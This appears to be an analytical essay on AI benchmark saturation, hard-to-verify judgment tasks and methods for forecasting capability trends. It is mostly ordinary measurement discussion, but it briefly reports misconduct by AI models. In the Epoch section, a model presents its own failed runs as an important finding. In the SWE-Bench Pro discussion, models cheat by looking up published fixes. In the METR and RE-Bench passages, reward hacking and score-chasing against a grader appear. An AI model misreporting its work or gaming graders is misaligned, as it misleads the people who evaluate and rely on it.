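Long, complex tasks can still saturate. Slay the Spire is a card-based strategy game in which an early choice may decide a fight much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Feedback in this game comes late but is easy to collect, because a computer can play a run and record the result without human supervision.

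Software work shows a similar divide. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents at AI companies completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Its examples are reimplementing a program, finding security vulnerabilities and making code run faster. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, acting stealthily and anticipating what an adversary would do.

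Choosing what to research has almost none of the properties that make training easy. It can take months to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing, and experts may still disagree afterwards. *TastyBench* uses the term "research taste" for the judgment a researcher needs when a decision has no obvious route to the right answer. It separates strategic taste (which problem to work on) from tactical taste (how to approach it). Office work is also often hard to train on because the information a person needs is scattered across old documents, conversations and the habits of colleagues. An RL environment has to reproduce all of that before a model can practise.

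The time needed for expert feedback is easy to underestimate. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million graded answers. If an expert needed ten minutes to grade each one, the grading would take nearly 890,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. A language model with a rubric can grade the answers instead, but then experts have to check how well it grades.

### Choosing between research proposals

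*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a good idea for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in answer to various research questions. Four experienced researchers independently scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which a researcher felt strongly confident about their preference after the discussion.

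They needed these filters because experts often disagree. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of a colleague in the other discussion pair an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and the confidence filter raised agreement to 68%, and it reached 77% in the final set. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

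At 77% agreement, even a perfect judge would lose marks. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77 .$$

This gives a q of about 0.87, so a judge who always chose the better proposal would match the benchmark's labels about 87% of the time. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the filtered labels should be more reliable than the second opinions.

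The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, and almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general agentic benchmarks. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is therefore fairly reliable, but the scores are too uncertain to rank the models with much confidence.

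Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, while the researchers may prefer a proposal that strays from the question but is more worthwhile. Baig and colleagues take these results as a reason to think future models could close the gap.

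A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance to think. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time might help models more than people, or the reverse. The benchmark measures quick judgments, which matter less to a research programme than opinions formed over weeks.

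### METR's judgment tasks

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier software tasks. In one new task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

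In the same account, METR rates the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on this task as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models therefore improved noticeably in a year but still didn't produce anything that METR's researchers valued. These findings are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard for a competent design and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation.

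Models performed worse than humans on another task, which asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a task of this type, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, as one of five in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. That task draws on conceptual arguments that people have rated. Human ratings are the only available answer key for such arguments, so a model that reasoned better than the raters would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Mathematics benchmarks don't have this problem once their answer keys are correct.

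A single model can do well on verifiable tasks but poorly on more open-ended ones. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

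### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Most judgment benchmarks are small and artificial, but AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the second group as complex inference coding.

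These two figures suggest that verifiability alone doesn't explain how well models do on a task. Serving code is fairly easy to check, because an engineer can measure its speed and whether its outputs are right. That should make it a good target for reinforcement learning, yet it had by far the lower success rate. A likely reason is that the code belongs to a large private system with many details an outsider wouldn't know. The tasks may also just be harder. A grader makes training possible, but the developer still needs enough similar tasks and a way to give the model the context.

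OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original, more verifiable ones, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The length predicted from the same models' benchmark scores was 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google.

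For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmarks imply a task length of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so those estimates are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, not measured directly. Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, which would lower the success rate at every task length. Both problems could exaggerate the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain a factor of 133.

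OpenAI's figures also suggest why the agents fail. They complete four in five tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and nearly half of those ten to twenty times as long. If length were the main obstacle, success would fall much faster as tasks got longer. Missing context, unclear instructions and impossible requests fit this pattern better, because they can cause failure on a short task almost as easily as on a long one.

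People still do most of the strategic work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in an earlier instalment published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

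### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. It grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round published in October, which tested six models on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the rubric's requirements on average.

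Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have accepted the work.

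A score of 65% can overstate how close the models are to replacing workers, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones, and acceptable work has to meet all of them. If a model independently meets each of a rubric's 20 requirements 95% of the time, it will average 95%, but only 36% of its work will meet all 20. At 99% per requirement, 82% will. The last few points of a rubric score can therefore matter more to an employer than all the earlier ones.

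In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The choice of tasks partly explains why the models always fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will keep falling short on the test however much work they take over. Lists of beaten benchmarks are biased in the opposite direction.

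### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real, paid freelance projects from 23 fields, judging the work by whether a client would accept it. According to results quoted in a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. These scores date from the GPT-5 generation, before most of the progress described above, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

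In that early round, the work was below a professional standard in 45.6% of failures and incomplete or in an unusable form in 35.7%. A program can detect a missing or corrupt file, so developers could train models fairly directly to avoid many failures of the second kind. Training them to avoid finished but mediocre work would be harder, because someone with taste has to recognise it.

Results on tests of professional work also depend on which professions the tests include. OpenAI's GDPval is meant to represent the economy broadly. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise this breadth in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, arguing that AI's effects are concentrated in a few kinds of work and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, including chip design, law,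 finance and biology. It leaves out government and real estate.

Their argument makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models. But GDPx is less useful for estimating how much of all work AI could do, because its designers chose the fields for their value to AI companies' customers. An average score can also hide a weakness that matters to a particular employer. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

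The tests in SWE-bench check whether a patch behaves correctly, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, fits the existing design and will be easy to change later. So even a score of 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro doesn't show how many of the patches a maintainer would merge. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a study of how success on SWE-bench Verified tasks translates into real-world effectiveness.

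### A growing gap or a later start?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own first test, agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. That result establishes a gap, but to show that it is growing, they would need to measure open-ended work at least twice. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

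The opposing view is that open-ended tasks are saturating too, but started later. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick asked it to make something impressive to share with readers, and without further guidance it produced a video that, in Mollick's view, showed expert-level creativity and judgment. But the model could choose a project that suited it, which an employee can rarely do. Mollick agrees that the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

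A widening gap is compatible with both views. Progress on a benchmark usually follows an S-shaped curve. On a simple curve of this type, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), rises at a constant rate, which is a convenient measure of the speed of progress. Suppose that verifiable tasks start at 50% and gain 2 units of log-odds a year, while open-ended tasks start at 1.8% and gain either 2 units a year or half a unit.

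| Year | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks, same pace | Open-ended tasks, quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% | 7.6% |

Even if both kinds of task improve at the same pace, the gap between their scores widens from 48 points to 76 in the first year. It then shrinks to 12 points by the third year, whereas it would stay above 90 if one kind improved more slowly. Comparing how fast scores rise from the same starting level distinguishes the two cases.

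Scores on OpenAI's research tasks and SWE-Bench Pro can be roughly compared because both started at about 23%. Scores on the research tasks rose to 46% in seven months, a gain of about 0.15 units of log-odds a month. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose to 80.3% in eight months, or about 0.32 units a month, but some of that gain came from models looking up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Jain blocked lookup, and subtracting 14 points from the 80.3% leaves a gain of about 0.23 units a month. By this estimate, scores rose roughly one and a half to two times as fast on the benchmark as on the real tasks.

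The comparison suggests an answer between the two views, in which performance on real tasks is improving quickly, but more slowly than on the benchmark. The comparison is imprecise because the tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over can change from month to month. As agents get better, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it. Many of these tasks are also well defined, so they are probably easier to verify than the choice of a research direction.

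There is less evidence of progress on tasks that require only judgment. METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose over a year, but nearly all models score too close to chance on TASTE to reveal a trend. The uncertainty in each TASTE score is about ten points, so a real improvement of that size could also go unnoticed. Reducing the uncertainty to three points would take roughly 1,000 pairs of proposals, and researchers would have to read, discuss and score enough proposals to form those pairs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

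## Can benchmark progress be forecast?

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores, especially in mathematics, although some forecasts about software in 2025 were too high. Fitting a curve to past scores works reasonably well in the middle of a benchmark's life but badly at the beginning and end. Researchers have therefore built scales that combine many tests or measure tasks by how long they take people, but the best known of these also ran out of hard tasks in 2026.

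### The record so far

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised an early test of forecasters in 2021. They competed for prizes by predicting the best scores that models would reach on several benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
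| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The gain on MMLU was 1.8 times what the forecasters expected, and the gain on MATH was 3.9 times, measured in log-odds from the scores in the original papers. They had not expected a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025. But on a question about image classifiers' resistance to deliberately altered pictures, progress was slower than they predicted.

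The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model announced in the last days of June. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so if the deadline had been a week earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. One release can decide whether a forecast looks good, so any single contest is weak evidence about forecasters' skill.

Forecasters in a larger tournament in 2022 also expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, about scores in mid-2025. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that models reached on MATH and 7.2% to the result on MMLU, while the experts gave 21.4% and 25%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The superforecasters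 were further off despite their better general record.

Some forecasters then expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out in August that the best score had reached only 75%, a little less than half of the predicted gain in log-odds. The forecast also did not account for broken tasks, which probably limit a legitimate score to about 84%.

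ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a similar disappointment. He had seen reasonable arguments that a great deal more reinforcement learning would bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 had just measured 2 hours 17 minutes. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so the arguments were wrong about the date by roughly half a year.

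Forecasting errors in 2026 were again underestimates of progress. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 already made her forecast feel much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the best models had a time horizon of about one working week, near the top of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

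Cotra had extrapolated mainly from the long-run trend since 2019. At the faster pace METR has measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the five-hour horizon of late 2025 would grow to about 40 hours by the end of 2026. Extrapolation therefore held up well as a method, and most of her error came from giving the recent data too little weight. The early-2026 forecast in *METR Time Horizons* of a return to the seven-month doubling pace has also been too low so far.

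### Extrapolating an S-curve

Forecasters usually extrapolate a score with the S-shaped curve on which log-odds, also called logits, rise at a constant rate:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + rt)}}, \qquad \ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + rt .$$

Here r is the gain per month, and two scores are enough to fix the line.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, a gain of about 0.32 logits a month. The second score, from June 2026, is 1.41 logits, and 95% is 2.94. At that rate, scores would gain the remaining 1.53 logits in just under five months, reaching 95% near the end of October 2026.

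That calculation assumes that a perfect solver would score 100%. If broken tasks put the noise ceiling at c, the curve becomes

$$s(t) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-(a + rt)}} ,$$

and the same two scores lead to very different forecasts.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain per month (logits) | Forecast 4.7 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 95.0% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 88.4% |
| 85% | 0.48 | 84.5% |

All three curves pass through both observed scores. If the ceiling is 85% or 90%, scores never reach 95%, and a forecaster who waits for that score will conclude that progress has stalled. A score from the fourth month would help choose between the curves, which give 53%, 57% and 61% for that date. But in practice new models arrive at irregular intervals, and their scores differ by more than the curves do.

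A forecaster can't take the ceiling directly from an audit, because models pass some of the broken tasks too. The forecast also changes if we subtract the 14 points that may have come from cheating by looking up published fixes. The rate falls to 0.23 logits a month, and the wait for 95% doubles to 9.7 months.

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% in October, but on the repaired version of the benchmark, so a bet on 95% by the end of October would have been hard to settle. This problem is common because designers tend to repair or replace a benchmark as scores approach its ceiling. A useful forecast has to specify the version, the harness and how it will be resolved if the benchmark changes.

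Progress is no easier to forecast when scores are near zero. On ARC-AGI-3, a line through the first few scores, all 0.5% or less, slopes downwards, but by early September the best score on the standard harness was 5.8 logits above the first one. The early scores contained almost no information about the rate of improvement because each depended on a handful of completed levels. An S-curve fit is most useful once scores on a benchmark have passed perhaps 10%, and by then the benchmark may be only a few months from saturation.

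### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A forecast over several years needs a measure that survives the saturation of any single test. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose, using a statistical model that Ho and colleagues (December 2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as the outcome of a contest between the two:

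$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} .$$

C<sub>m</sub> is the capability of model m and D<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α<sub>b</sub> measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small range of capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Psychologists use nearly the same equation, under the name item response theory, to compare people who took different exams.

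Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the older one and scores 50%. Model B scores 95% on the older one and 26% on the newer. Model C takes only the newer one and scores 73%. If the older benchmark has difficulty 0, then A has capability 0 and B has capability 2.9. B's score on the newer benchmark implies that its difficulty is about 4, and C's score then implies a capability of about 5. A and C never took the same benchmark, and neither benchmark alone would have compared them well, because C would have scored 99.3% on the older one and A 1.8% on the newer.

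The comparison depends entirely on B. Real data have many such links but also many gaps. Epoch AI uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. The zero and unit size of the capability scale are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI currently sets them so that GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

Errors in the benchmarks affect this scale too. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The equation has no ceiling below 100%, so it would place any model that scores 93% on a benchmark of slope 1 about 2.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, even if the model were far more capable. The same model's scores on harder tests can correct this underestimate, which is one reason to combine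 benchmarks.

The index's trend can also change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic from 5 November. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). A straight line fitted to the index in October 2025 would therefore have underestimated progress in 2026.

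### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a person needs for a task, whereas points on Epoch AI's index have no meaning outside that index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon works.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable measurement for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. METR then runs the AI agent six times on every task and has people check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

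The last step fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}} .$$

Here t is how long the task takes people, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-5's first published time horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.56. With these values, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

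The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's chart became famous because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Estimates of the pace differ, however.

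| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Version 1.0, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1 (January 2026), models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November figure comes from The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the variation reflects a real change of pace, but the estimates of 165 and 131 days cover the same period and mostly the same models. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range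 of difficulty.

### Why the time-horizon scale ran out

METR needs tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Version 1.1 of the task suite doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31 of 228, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR described the suite as already "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

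When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together near the top, but on METR's the estimates keep rising and become very uncertain, because few failures remain to show where the curve should come down. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

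In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks could fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to attempt one.

The update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. It also added more open-ended work, including the judgment tasks on which models did poorly. With these additions, METR could estimate GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. The new suite can measure longer time horizons than the old one, but it relies more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

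*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human completion times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

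The doubling time is stable because if every human time is too long by the same factor k, every horizon is too long by k. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up by log<sub>2</sub> k and its slope stays the same. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it moves the predicted date for any given horizon by a little more than four months, which is tolerable for a forecast several years ahead. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope. This would happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

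In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using data from 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, he replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are barely harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

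This flat, easy stretch doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because models crossed it before progress sped up. By METR's estimates, as Lee lists them, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, when models crossed the flat stretch, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, the later doubling time is 4.7 months. Fithian's correction therefore makes the acceleration look larger.

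### Does any scale have equal units?

Gregory Lewis raised a more general objection in August 2026, arguing that no measure of AI has units that each stand for the same amount of capability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Without such a scale, one cannot say that progress has doubled in speed. A higher number is good evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap has no settled meaning.

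METR's figures for the same three models illustrate the point.

| Scale | GPT-4 to o1, gain per month | o1 to Opus 4.6, gain per month | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1.7 | 49 | 28 times as fast |
| Doublings of the horizon | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.9 times as fast |
| log<sub>2</sub> of log<sub>2</sub> of minutes | 0.067 | 0.060 | slightly slower |

All three scales rank the models in the same order. The third is contrived, but the data don't rule it out as a measure of capability. Lewis shows that taking the first scale literally leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes were units of capability, this one update would have been a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

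Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizon may come more from how long tasks take people than from how AI improves. The time a person needs tends to multiply with each step up in difficulty, so a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty would have an exponentially growing time horizon. In METR's data, each additional 6 percentage points of raw score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

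The Epoch Capabilities Index has a related weakness. Its units come from the assumption that all benchmarks follow S-curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Someone who assumed other shapes could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others and still fit the scores.

METR's chart and Epoch AI's index both show progress accelerating from 2024. At about the same time, METR's chart moves from very short tasks to longer ones, and Epoch AI's index added many new reasoning benchmarks. Longer tasks separate models more sharply than short ones, because small improvements accumulate over many steps. Lewis thinks a shared change in the tests could have produced both accelerations, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it did. If it did, the two scales don't corroborate each other.

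The best reply is that many forecasts don't need equal units. One example is a forecast of when a model will first complete half of METR's 40-hour tasks. If the horizon passes 40 hours in a certain month, its logarithm passes log 40 in the same month, and any other rescaling that preserves the order gives the same date.

The choice of scale affects the prediction, since a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. But a forecaster can test that choice against later results without deciding what capability really is. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. Cotra's case suggests that such a trend can also predict horizons a year ahead to within about a factor of two.

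This reply holds for forecasts of dated events, but not for statements such as METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced twice as fast since October 2025, which compares distances on the index. Such comparisons depend on the assumption that Lewis disputes, and are best read as descriptions of the index.

A trend can also be regular on its own tasks but predict performance on others poorly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Extrapolations from benchmark scores already give horizons dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, Naam puts the ratios at 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied. If that continues, the gap will keep growing, and adjusting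 the benchmark trend by a fixed factor won't correct it.

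## How should saturation rates enter forecasts of automation?

Many people treat the fast saturation of benchmarks as a sign that AI will soon automate whole jobs. Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models solve graded tasks soon after researchers release them as a benchmark.
2. Developers can build graders for most of the tasks in a job.
3. Therefore AI can take over most jobs soon after developers build the graders.

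The first premise is roughly true of well-known benchmarks, and the second is uncertain. Even if both are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a job usually contains many tasks, and the last one to be automated may take much longer than the typical one.

### Which tasks get a benchmark

The well-known benchmarks released since 2023 had a median lifetime of about 15 months, but they are a poor sample of the tasks people do at work. Researchers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and easy grading also lets developers train on similar tasks, which shortens a benchmark's lifetime.

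Suppose a job has 100 kinds of task, of which 30 are easy to grade and 70 are hard to grade. AI will need 15 months to master each kind that is easy to grade and 60 months to master each kind that is hard to grade. Researchers build one benchmark for each of 27 kinds that are easy to grade and 7 that are hard to grade. These benchmarks last a median of 15 months and an average of 24 before AI masters them. Across all 100 kinds of task in the job, the median time to mastery is 60 months and the average is about 47.

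The real lag may be smaller. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research behind the *AI 2027* scenario, includes an estimate of the lag based on METR's ratings of how messy its tasks are. Those ratings partly reflect a lack of clear feedback. On tasks that take people less than an hour, the best model of February 2025 succeeded on about 60% of the messier ones. Models had passed that rate on the tidier tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. Both figures depend on a few models and cover only tasks that METR could score.

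The sample of benchmarks is also biased in the other direction. Nobody releases a benchmark for work that models already do well, such as summarising a short email, so the sample leaves out tasks whose benchmarks would have had a lifetime of zero. Benchmark lifetimes may therefore be a fair guide to when AI will take over the average task in some jobs, but they are a bad guide for hard-to-grade tasks, which are likely to be automated last.

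### Can developers build graders for most tasks?

The trade in RL environments is some evidence that they can. Developers already buy graders for expense reports and customer records, and a language model with a rubric can grade a legal memo, if imperfectly. But a grader may measure only part of what an employer wants. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have refused to merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on the benchmark produces an acceptable patch on about 40% of the tasks. (Maintainers also turn down some patches by people, so the shortfall isn't all due to AI.)

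Agents may also depend on the grader while they work. In RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering, agents do tasks such as making a model-training program run faster, and they can check their score at any time. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, who contributed to *Timelines Forecast*, noted that the agents checked it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and keeping whatever scored best. That strategy doesn't work on jobs where a client judges the result a week later.

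Lifland says that progress on tasks that are easy to evaluate has repeatedly surprised him, but that he has seen less real-world effect than he would have expected. He acknowledges that models may keep improving on these tasks largely by trying many things, and that he may be underrating work that people would find hard to describe as tasks.

Developers can therefore plausibly build some kind of grader for most tasks. But the argument also requires that work that passes the grader be good enough to use.

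### A job waits for its slowest task

Suppose a job consists of ten types of task, and each has an 80% chance of being within AI's reach in two years. If the ten are independent, the chance that AI can do all of them by then is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 .$$

So a forecaster could be right that each task is likely to be automated within two years, and still have to give the whole job an 11% chance of being automated in that time.

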